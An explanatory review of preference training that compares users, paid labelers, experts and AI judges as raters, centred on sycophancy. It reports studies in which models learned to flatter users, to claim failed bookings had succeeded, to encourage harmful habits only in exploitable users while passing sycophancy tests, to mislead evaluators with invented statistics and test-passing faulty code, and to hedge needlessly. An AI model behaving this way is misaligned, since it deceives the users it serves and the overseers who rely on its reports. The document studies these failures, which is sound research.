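# Expert annotators and AI feedback as substitutes for user ratings in preference training

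## What does it mean to replace user ratings in preference training?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next word. This training alone makes a poor assistant, because the model may respond to a question with more questions in the same style instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further. In a large part of this later training, called preference training, they collect judgments about which of several answers to a request is better and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

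The rater is whoever judges the answers. The user who made the request is the obvious candidate, since users are numerous, work for free and know what they wanted. But users may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes of the flattery that made the company withdraw an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025. A developer can instead ask a paid labeler, a professional in the field or another language model to judge. It is not obvious that this brings training any closer to what users need, since it might only replace the users' biases with those of the new rater.

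Suppose a user with a cold writes that she is going to take antibiotics left over from last winter, because she thinks they kill cold viruses and she wants to be well by Friday. She is mistaken, since antibiotics act on bacteria and colds are caused by viruses. The assistant produces two answers. Answer A warmly agrees that it's a good idea to catch the cold early and tells her to get some rest too. Answer B is friendly enough, but it tells her that the tablets will do nothing for a cold and may have side effects, then explains what can ease the symptoms and when to see a doctor. The training rewards whichever answer the rater picks.

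### From a judgment to a model's behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the sequence of steps that became standard. Its model, InstructGPT, was OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of requests (about 13,000 in this case), and the model learns to imitate them. This teaches it to respond to a request at all, but good written answers are expensive, and matters such as tone often have no single right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

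The second step is to collect comparisons. The model produces several answers to the same request, and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

Raters cannot read every answer that a model will produce in training, so in the third step the developer trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number. It can score any answer, including ones that no rater has seen.

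In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant answers new requests, the reward model rather than a person scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model, because otherwise the assistant may exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving.

In practice, developers repeat this loop many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a continuing process more than a one-time algorithm. Developers also mix signals. OpenAI, for example, combines several sources of reward and has to decide how much weight to give each one. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, but they depend just as much on the raters' choices.

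The link between choices and scores is normally the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability that a rater prefers A to B is one half when their scores are equal. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result because the probability depends only on the difference.

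Training uses the formula in reverse. The developer starts with the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 73 of 100 raters choose A, the warm, mistaken answer about antibiotics. The best fit then puts A about one point above B, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards A. If a different 100 raters judge the same two answers and 90 choose B, the best fit puts B about 2.2 points above A, and the assistant is pushed towards B. The formula contains nothing about antibiotics or viruses, so the facts enter the training only through the raters' choices.

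A real reward model fits thousands of requests at once, so its scores depend on patterns across many pairs rather than on any single pair. It can learn the wrong pattern even when every individual choice is sound. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that if most user claims in a dataset are correct, raters will rightly prefer answers that confirm them, but the model may learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

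### Four kinds of rater

End users rate answers to their own requests. The rating can be a thumbs-up, a vote between two answers, or something less deliberate. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, and mentions a return visit the next day as another possible signal.

A paid labeler follows written instructions to compare answers to other people's requests and doesn't need expertise in the subject. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 labelers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and chose them with a screening test. They generally told labelers to skip items that required expertise they lacked. This is sensible, but it presumably leaves less data on the questions where a mistaken user most needs correcting.

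A domain expert has professional training in the subject of the answer, such as a physician for a question about a cold or a lawyer for one about a lease. OpenAI also has "expert testers" who try out each new model before release, but their expertise is in how the model should behave, and they don't need to know more about medicine than the user does.

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person, and preference training on its judgments is called AI feedback, or RLAIF. The attraction is largely cost. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that AI rankings are much cheaper than human ones and easier to produce in bulk. The developer often gives the judge a text to work from, such as a rubric (a list of criteria, often with points) or a constitution (a set of written principles). Anthropic's published *Claude’s Constitution* explicitly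 separates helpfulness from "pleasing the user" and ties it to care for people's "deep interests".

### What changes when the rater changes

Replacing one rater with another can change what the rater knows, what the developer tells the rater to look for, and whether the rater is the person the answer agrees or disagrees with.

| Rater | Knowledge of the subject | What guides the judgment | Is this the person agreed with or corrected? |
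|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Varies; mistaken in the antibiotics case | Mostly the user's own wishes | Yes |
| Paid labeler | General | The developer's instructions | No, but may play the part |
| Domain expert | Professional | Instructions or a rubric, and professional norms | No |
| AI judge | Broad, with errors of its own | A prompt, rubric or constitution | No |

The instructions raters receive and the kind of rater can change independently. Ouyang and colleagues kept the same kind of rater but changed the instructions. They told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, since "this is what we really care about". A labeler following both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

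The rater's position in the exchange is the least obvious of the three. Answer B tells the user with the cold that she is wrong. A labeler who reads the same answer has nothing at stake and may judge it more impartially, but knows only the text of the request. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their labelers may misread what a user intended. A developer can also deliberately make the labeler's position more like the user's. For the widely used HH-RLHF dataset, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves.

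Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared that dataset with two others: Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between answers on an open platform, and Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries to study diverse values. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was +23.4 percentage points among Chatbot Arena's real users, +3.4 among the crowdworkers playing the user, and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their requests, answers and instructions as well as in who the raters are, so these margins can't show how much the rater's position affects the preference for agreement. The researchers conclude only that the measured preference depends on who is asked,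 what examples they see and what judgment the protocol calls for.

### Sycophancy, the interest in truth, and the gap

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user when the facts or the situation call for correction. Agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic. If the user had written that antibiotics are useless against a cold, a warm "yes, exactly" would have been the right answer.

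*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test with three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a stated belief; the response must shift towards it; and the shift must reduce accuracy, scrutiny or due caution. Answer A meets all three. Warmth that does not meet the third condition is not sycophancy. The test also covers responses that contain no outright falsehood. In one example, a student wants to hear that an advisor is overreacting and that a paper's introduction is ready for a top conference. An assistant that simply says yes leaves out a caveat the student needs. People do not always agree on how to apply the test. Three annotators used it on 48 items and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 on the final verdict, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

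*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. This excludes errors the model would have made anyway. If someone asks neutrally what to take for a cold and the assistant recommends antibiotics, the error comes from ignorance. It harms the patient just as much, but it has a different cause and perhaps a different remedy.

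The claim that sycophancy fails users depends on what they are owed. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things a developer might try to align an AI system with, including a person's instructions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences and interests. A rating is a revealed preference because it shows what someone picked. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that such preferences can be misinformed or harmful. The interest in truth is closer to an ideal preference, since it is the accuracy users would want from an answer if they were informed and had reflected. The user with the cold wants to be well by Friday, and if she knew that the tablets could not help with that, she would want the assistant to tell her. Her interest in B therefore follows from her own aim and doesn't require her to value accuracy for its own sake. She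 might also reasonably want the correction to be kind or short.

Nobody observes an informed preference directly. *Position* (2024), a paper on human–AI alignment, says that researchers who aim for informed preferences must apply "a corrective lens or filter" to the preferences they do observe, and lists this as a drawback. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) says that the usual conditions for an idealized preference (full information, no pressure, enough time to think) are choices about which of a person's wishes should prevail. Somebody has to make those choices, and using a substitute rater is one way to do so.

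Finally, the gap is the difference between what wins a user's approval when she reads an answer and what serves her interest in truth. Recommender systems, the software that picks videos and posts, have an older version of this problem. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) points to people who watch more television than they later endorse, and argues that informed and perhaps retrospective judgments are better than immediate ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems, that satisfying a preference in the moment may cause regret later. Often there is little or no gap. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe and gets a good one will approve of it both before and after making the pancakes, and OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as a fairly reliable sign that something went wrong. The antibiotics case is different because the user can't see why B is better unless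 she already knows she is mistaken.

### Two positions

The user may well pick A, although plenty of people would be grateful for B. A labeler who knows the medicine or looks it up, and is told to put truth first, will pick B. One who is unsure and is told to reward a supportive tone could pick either. The physician will pick B but might still mark it down for leaving out a warning sign. An AI judge will probably pick B too, provided its training data was accurate about the medicine and its principles do not rank comfort above correction. These are guesses about an easy case. When physicians disagree among themselves, it is much less clear which answer would be the expert's choice.

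One view is that users reward agreement because they lack the relevant knowledge and are the ones being complimented, so a rater who knows more and has no such stake will reward the truth. The opposing view is that new raters bring new biases, because labelers, physicians, judge models and the people who write their instructions also have blind spots and tastes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that feedback from AI judges is easy to scale but may carry over the judge model's biases. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of their labelers and, through the labeling instructions, the researchers' own. Deciding between these views requires checking the resulting model against something other than its raters' approval, since a model that has absorbed their bias will score well with them.

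Both can be partly true of the same model. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, the model it was trained from. GPT-3 had no preference training, so this does not show that labelers do better than users would have. InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that this was partly why the reward model favored hedging.

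## Where do user ratings part from users' interest in truth?

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of user ratings going wrong in a commercial assistant. OpenAI had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT.

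OpenAI's new model did well in the usual offline tests and in the A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the developer compares their reactions with other users'. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). Some expert testers warned that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh users' measured approval against a few testers' unease, and it decided to launch the model.

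The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version. As well as flattering users, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

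The case is weaker evidence about user ratings than it first appears, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal. OpenAI's second account gives only an "early assessment" that the changes together weakened a "primary reward signal" that had been holding sycophancy in check, and it does not say what that signal was. If the signal came from paid labelers or an AI judge, the episode would be some evidence that such raters restrain flattery, but nobody outside the company can tell. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams reached a firmer conclusion, tracing the fault to too much weight on exchanges users had liked, but they give no measurements either.

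OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI already had raters who saw the problem, and it overruled them because users disagreed.

### Training on approval

Meta ran something closer to a controlled experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. It trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to a reward model predicting heart emojis. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Meta randomly assigned real users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When hearts were weighted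 too heavily, the model learned to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation.

Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts grew, and safety scores fell in both versions. Some loss is to be expected whenever a third goal competes with two others. The helpfulness score predicts what Meta's annotators would prefer, so its fall means that users and annotators preferred different responses, but it doesn't show whose preferences were closer to the truth.

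*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, explains why its developers decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-ups. In a small study, the predictor's rankings of versions largely matched those of their main reward model, but it had several faults as a training target. People tend to skip the button when the assistant asks a clarifying question and press it when they get a concrete answer, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. They also press it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. And the predictor gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the quality of the latest reply. Much of this comes from when people press the button and has little to do with what they want. After a failed experiment, the developers kept the predictor only as one extra score for ranking candidate answers.

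Simulations had already produced worse behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one of four settings, the assistant tries to book a flight or a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, a user asks a therapy chatbot to support a harmful habit such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage the habit.

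Most people probably wouldn't reward harmful answers, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that such answers could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation and encourage only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. The model then showed nothing unusual on standard tests for sycophancy.

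Mixing in safety data made little difference to the harmful behavior, even when it was up to three quarters of the training data. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying but also led it to talk users out of booking at all.

Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. The failures that OpenAI and Meta have since described are cruder, mostly general flattery and cheerful goodbyes. But targeting of particular users would be hard to spot in figures averaged over all users, so its absence from these accounts is not very reassuring. The simulations also suggest that substitute raters have an advantage unrelated to expertise. A model usually knows nothing about the individual annotator who will judge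 its answer, so it can learn to exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share.

### What agreement does to people

The gap between user ratings and users' interests is larger if flattery affects how people judge their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or proposes to do, and found that on average the models did so 49% more often than people. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are now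 old, so the rates may not hold for current assistants.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns.

| Change with the sycophantic AI | Imagined quarrels | Own conflict, live chat |
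|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of the participants who got the critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic one. Neither telling participants that the reply came from an AI nor making its tone more neutral weakened the effect.

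Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Training on their ratings would have favored the replies that made them less willing to apologize.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition (the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval), so they don't show how users would rate an answer that raised the other side's view without passing judgment. In the live chat, the model had only the participant's account of the dispute. Some participants may well have been in the right, in which case their greater confidence was not a mistake.

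Tasks with a known answer avoid the second difficulty. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to guess the hidden rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. A chatbot then gave each participant another sequence that fit the rule, and the participant guessed again. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people start with something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

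When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when they came from an ordinary chatbot (GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to choose). On a 100-point scale, participants' confidence fell by 57 points with the random sequences, which kept contradicting their guesses, and rose by 5 points with the chatbot. More people dropped out of the random condition before giving a final rating, but the difference is too large for dropout to explain much of it.

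The mechanism needs no vanity on the user's part. By Bayes' rule, a person who has seen the data d0 and then a new example d1 should update her belief in a hypothesis h as follows:

p(h | d0, d1) ∝ p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0)

This works if d1 comes from the world. A sycophantic assistant instead picks an example that fits the hypothesis the user has just stated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten sequences fit "even numbers going up by two", a hundred fit "any even numbers", and the user thinks the two rules equally likely. She states the first rule and the assistant offers 8-10-12. A random draw would produce that sequence 1 time in 10 under her rule and 1 time in 100 under the other, so her confidence in her rule rises from 50% to about 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. If the true rule is "any even numbers", nine in ten examples drawn at random from it would refute hers immediately.

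Batista and Griffiths prove that the examples bring such users no closer to the truth on average, although each user grows more confident in her first guess. Every example in their experiment was accurate, so a rater who checked the chatbot's statements one by one would have found no errors to penalize.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice the sycophancy. Some blamed themselves for asking poor questions.

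With so few participants, there could be a real difference despite the similar ratings, and students did report more progress and more alternative ideas with the corrective chatbot. But if people rate a useless assistant about as helpful as a useful one, a reward model would learn little from their ratings.

### Why users misjudge

User ratings diverge from users' interest in truth partly because users often can't check the answer. The woman with the cold asks because she doesn't know how antibiotics work, and the customer in the simulated booking never sees the failed request. Users may also take agreement as a sign of quality. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest".

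Users also rate an answer before they see its consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. An automated classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by confirming a theory of persecution or by scripting every message to a romantic partner. Flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. But ratings fell well below average when the harm to a user's actions or value judgments had already happened. Users in these conversations often expressed regret, saying, for instance, "it wasn't me" after sending a message the assistant wrote. Where users had apparently come to believe something false, ratings stayed above average, presumably because the users had not found out it was false.

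These are correlations. Users rated whole conversations, nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. The pattern does suggest a limit to the obvious remedy of asking users again later, which helps only if they have discovered the mistake by then. The woman with the cold will probably recover in a week or so whatever she takes, and she may credit the tablets.

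Finally, the user giving the rating is also the person being corrected. One student in the study by Bo and colleagues was sure that a program was not "overfitting" (fitting its training examples too closely to work on new ones), but the corrective chatbot said it was. The student ignored the advice, left the fault in place and later gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability because it had insisted on the point. The student's lack of knowledge also played a part, and in practice this is hard to separate from the effect of being corrected.

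A substitute rater removes only some of the three difficulties. A physician who compares the two answers about antibiotics has the knowledge to judge them and no pride at stake. But like the user, she rates them before anyone has acted on them, so she can only predict what the patient will do with the advice.

### What users know better

Most requests don't involve a mistaken belief that the answer should correct. For these, users have advantages over annotators because they know what they are trying to do, how much they already understand and whether the answer helped. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* makes this case against relying on annotators, whose guidelines describe what researchers think users want. Someone who pastes suggested code into her own program and sees it crash has evidence that no annotator has, so her thumbs-down is worth taking seriously.

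Meta's researchers also found that ratings correlate with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of thumbs-downs on a person's first day was associated with 7% lower odds of still using the assistant in the second week, and the same rise in hearts with 8% higher odds. They interpret this as a sign that ratings track lasting satisfaction, which may be right. But participants in the *Science* experiments were more inclined to return to the model that flattered them, so retention doesn't show whether an assistant is useful or flattering.

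The GPT-4o episode partly supports trusting users' judgment. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the most vocal users complained of absurd flattery as soon as the update came out. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". The users who complained may not have been the ones who liked the model in the A/B test. Or people may enjoy one flattering reply but tire of many, in which case the problem is having users rate each reply separately, rather than relying on users at all.

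Users are also the only authority on some of what they want. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, a less validating model, some people said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By October the company was letting customers choose a friendlier personality. Users who complain this way may want agreement, which training should perhaps resist, or warmth, which is compatible with being told the truth, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which.

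## Do paid labelers judge more truthfully than users?

Paid labelers should have an advantage over users, since they are not the ones being corrected and a developer can choose, instruct and check them. The size of this advantage is hard to estimate because none of the studies below had users and labelers judge the same answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta came closest to a direct comparison when they audited the Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment datasets.

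The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left about 41,800. A language model then judged whether each claim was valid and rated how far each answer agreed with it, on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to outright endorsement. The table gives the margin by which raters favored the more agreeable answer, in percentage points.

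| Type of claim | Users (Chatbot Arena) | Crowdworkers playing the user (HH-RLHF) | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid, from a user open to disagreement | −3.5 | +6.7 | +4.1 |

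Over all claims, the crowdworkers favored agreement slightly more than the users did. This is weak evidence about sycophancy, because HH-RLHF contains a larger share of valid claims, and raters should prefer agreement with those. It is more informative that users favored agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims much more strongly than crowdworkers did. Someone who insists that she was right to ignore her sister's calls is defending her own conduct, so a personal stake is likely to matter most for claims of this kind.

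The last row shows the opposite. Users who had said something invalid but seemed open to disagreement slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, while both groups of paid raters preferred the more agreeable one. Crowdworkers also did no better than users when outright failures were counted. In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, only the preferred answer went along with something it should have challenged, and in 8.8% only the rejected answer did. For HH-RLHF the figures were 8.8% and 6.4%, so raters in both datasets favored the worse answer by about two points. The difference was close to zero in Community Alignment. Even there, annotators in the United States favored the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when a factual claim was invalid, though this is based on only 375 comparisons.

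The datasets differ in more than who rates the answers. Chatbot Arena voters usually compare two different models, so a vote for the more capable model can look like a vote for agreement if that model is also warmer. These voters also made more invalid claims than the users in HH-RLHF and were more often hostile to disagreement. Annotators for Community Alignment see four answers at a time instead of two.

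The results also depend on which language model does the grading. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the grading with other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave users a larger overall margin than crowdworkers (+10.2 against +7.1), and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both groups +9.2. Noise of this size probably can't produce a 20-point difference on invalid moral claims, but a difference in the requests could. The researchers also trained no model on any of these labels (their one training experiment used AI judges), so they can't say how much the difference would affect an assistant's behavior.

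### Detachment and competence

A developer can get a detached labeler by hiring any stranger, but has to look for a competent one. An older experiment gives some idea of how much detachment alone helps.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by how probable Anthropic's Claude 2 rated each one. For each misconception, they prepared one answer that convincingly agreed with it and another that corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers then chose between the two. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconception, and they had no internet access or other way to check facts.

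The researchers expected this arrangement to make human feedback more reliable. The crowdworkers mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions grew harder. Nobody was correcting the crowdworkers, so wounded pride can't be the reason. Having no stake removes a motive for resisting a correction, but it doesn't help a labeler tell which of two confident answers is correct. Most labelers could probably get the antibiotics case right, but they would do worse on whether two particular drugs interact.

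The experiment favored sycophantic answers over truthful ones. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic answer, but didn't select the corrections this way. The crowdworkers' error rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday labeling, although preference training also searches for whatever raters find appealing. Claude 2's plausibility judgments may also differ from a person's. And since nobody who held the false beliefs took part, the experiment can't show how much better the crowdworkers did than the users would have done.

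The Meta audit contains one hint that detachment affects raters' judgments. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the margin in favor of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers. This would fit if people with a lot at stake want reassurance, while people who only imagine the situation want the user to be safe. But the datasets differ, so the result could also come from differences in the kinds of high-stakes requests each contains.

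Sharma and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the HH-RLHF labels themselves. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and then fitted the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α1φ1 + … + α23φ23)))

Here φi is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and αi is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores split up by feature. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also counted in an answer's favor, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Training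 on these crowdworkers' labels should therefore push the model towards both truthfulness and agreement with the user.

The reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on these labels, had much the same weakness. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input reduced its preference for sycophancy, so the model already had some of the missing competence, which the labels had not brought out.

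### Wrong answers that persuade

The limits of labelers matter more once a model has trained against them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about a long passage and to solve programming problems, both tasks with known answers. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct. For the questions, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes each time and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

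The researchers used three rewards. For the questions, they trained one reward model on the judgments of evaluators who had no time limit, and another on the votes of Chatbot Arena users. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
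|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: evaluators without a time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The first two rows show that learning from careful evaluators made the model's wrong answers more convincing by about as much as learning from users' votes did.

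The trained models fooled people in ways that a labeler under time pressure would struggle to catch. They invented statistics, quoted the passage selectively and argued consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the earlier version often contradicted itself. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones passed all of the three to five tests that a student typically wrote. In one case, a program passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the student's first test. The students put no less effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

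Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on part of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the question task, the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), although the passages averaged about 5,000. The model usually couldn't have known the answer, and the reward model never saw the passage, so training could improve little except how right the answers sounded. When the researchers gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward.

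They fixed only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues replied that many developers also truncate texts, and that a reward model that isn't given the passage represents a labeler who has no time to check the passage.

The criticism seems to seriously weaken the claim that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead, but it weakens the experiment's findings about people much less. Evaluators who were paid to be right and could consult the passage accepted roughly two thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right. Even before this training, they accepted more than 40% of the model's wrong answers. Three minutes is not long for a passage of that length, and more time or skill might have helped, but the researchers did not vary either.

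### Whose judgment the labels carry

A developer worried about such mistakes can select labelers who judge as its own staff do, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. To choose labelers, Ouyang and colleagues compared applicants' rankings of sample answers with their own and tested how applicants dealt with sensitive requests. The labelers they chose later agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

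Anthropic filtered less when it collected HH-RLHF. It left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the crowdworkers and did not select them by how often their judgments matched those of its researchers. When it measured the match afterwards, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. With two options, guessing alone gives 50%, so a correction for chance leaves

κ = (0.63 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.26

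and the same calculation for InstructGPT's 73% gives 0.46. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one measures agreement among labelers and the other agreement between labelers and researchers, on different requests.

Whether OpenAI's labels were more truthful depends on why Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers disagreed. Screening labelers for agreement with researchers raises accuracy if the researchers were better at spotting errors, but if they mostly had different tastes, it replaces the labelers' tastes with the developer's. An agreement rate is consistent with either explanation. Screening may also matter less than it seems, because a second group of InstructGPT labelers, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened group did (about 77% of the time).

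Shared instructions may explain much of how paid labelers judge. InstructGPT's needless hedging, for instance, seems to come partly from what OpenAI told its labelers to reward. Coyne describes labelers in this role as an extension of the designers' own judgment. This benefits a mistaken user if the instructions put accuracy above pleasing her, but OpenAI's instructions for the training data put helpfulness first.

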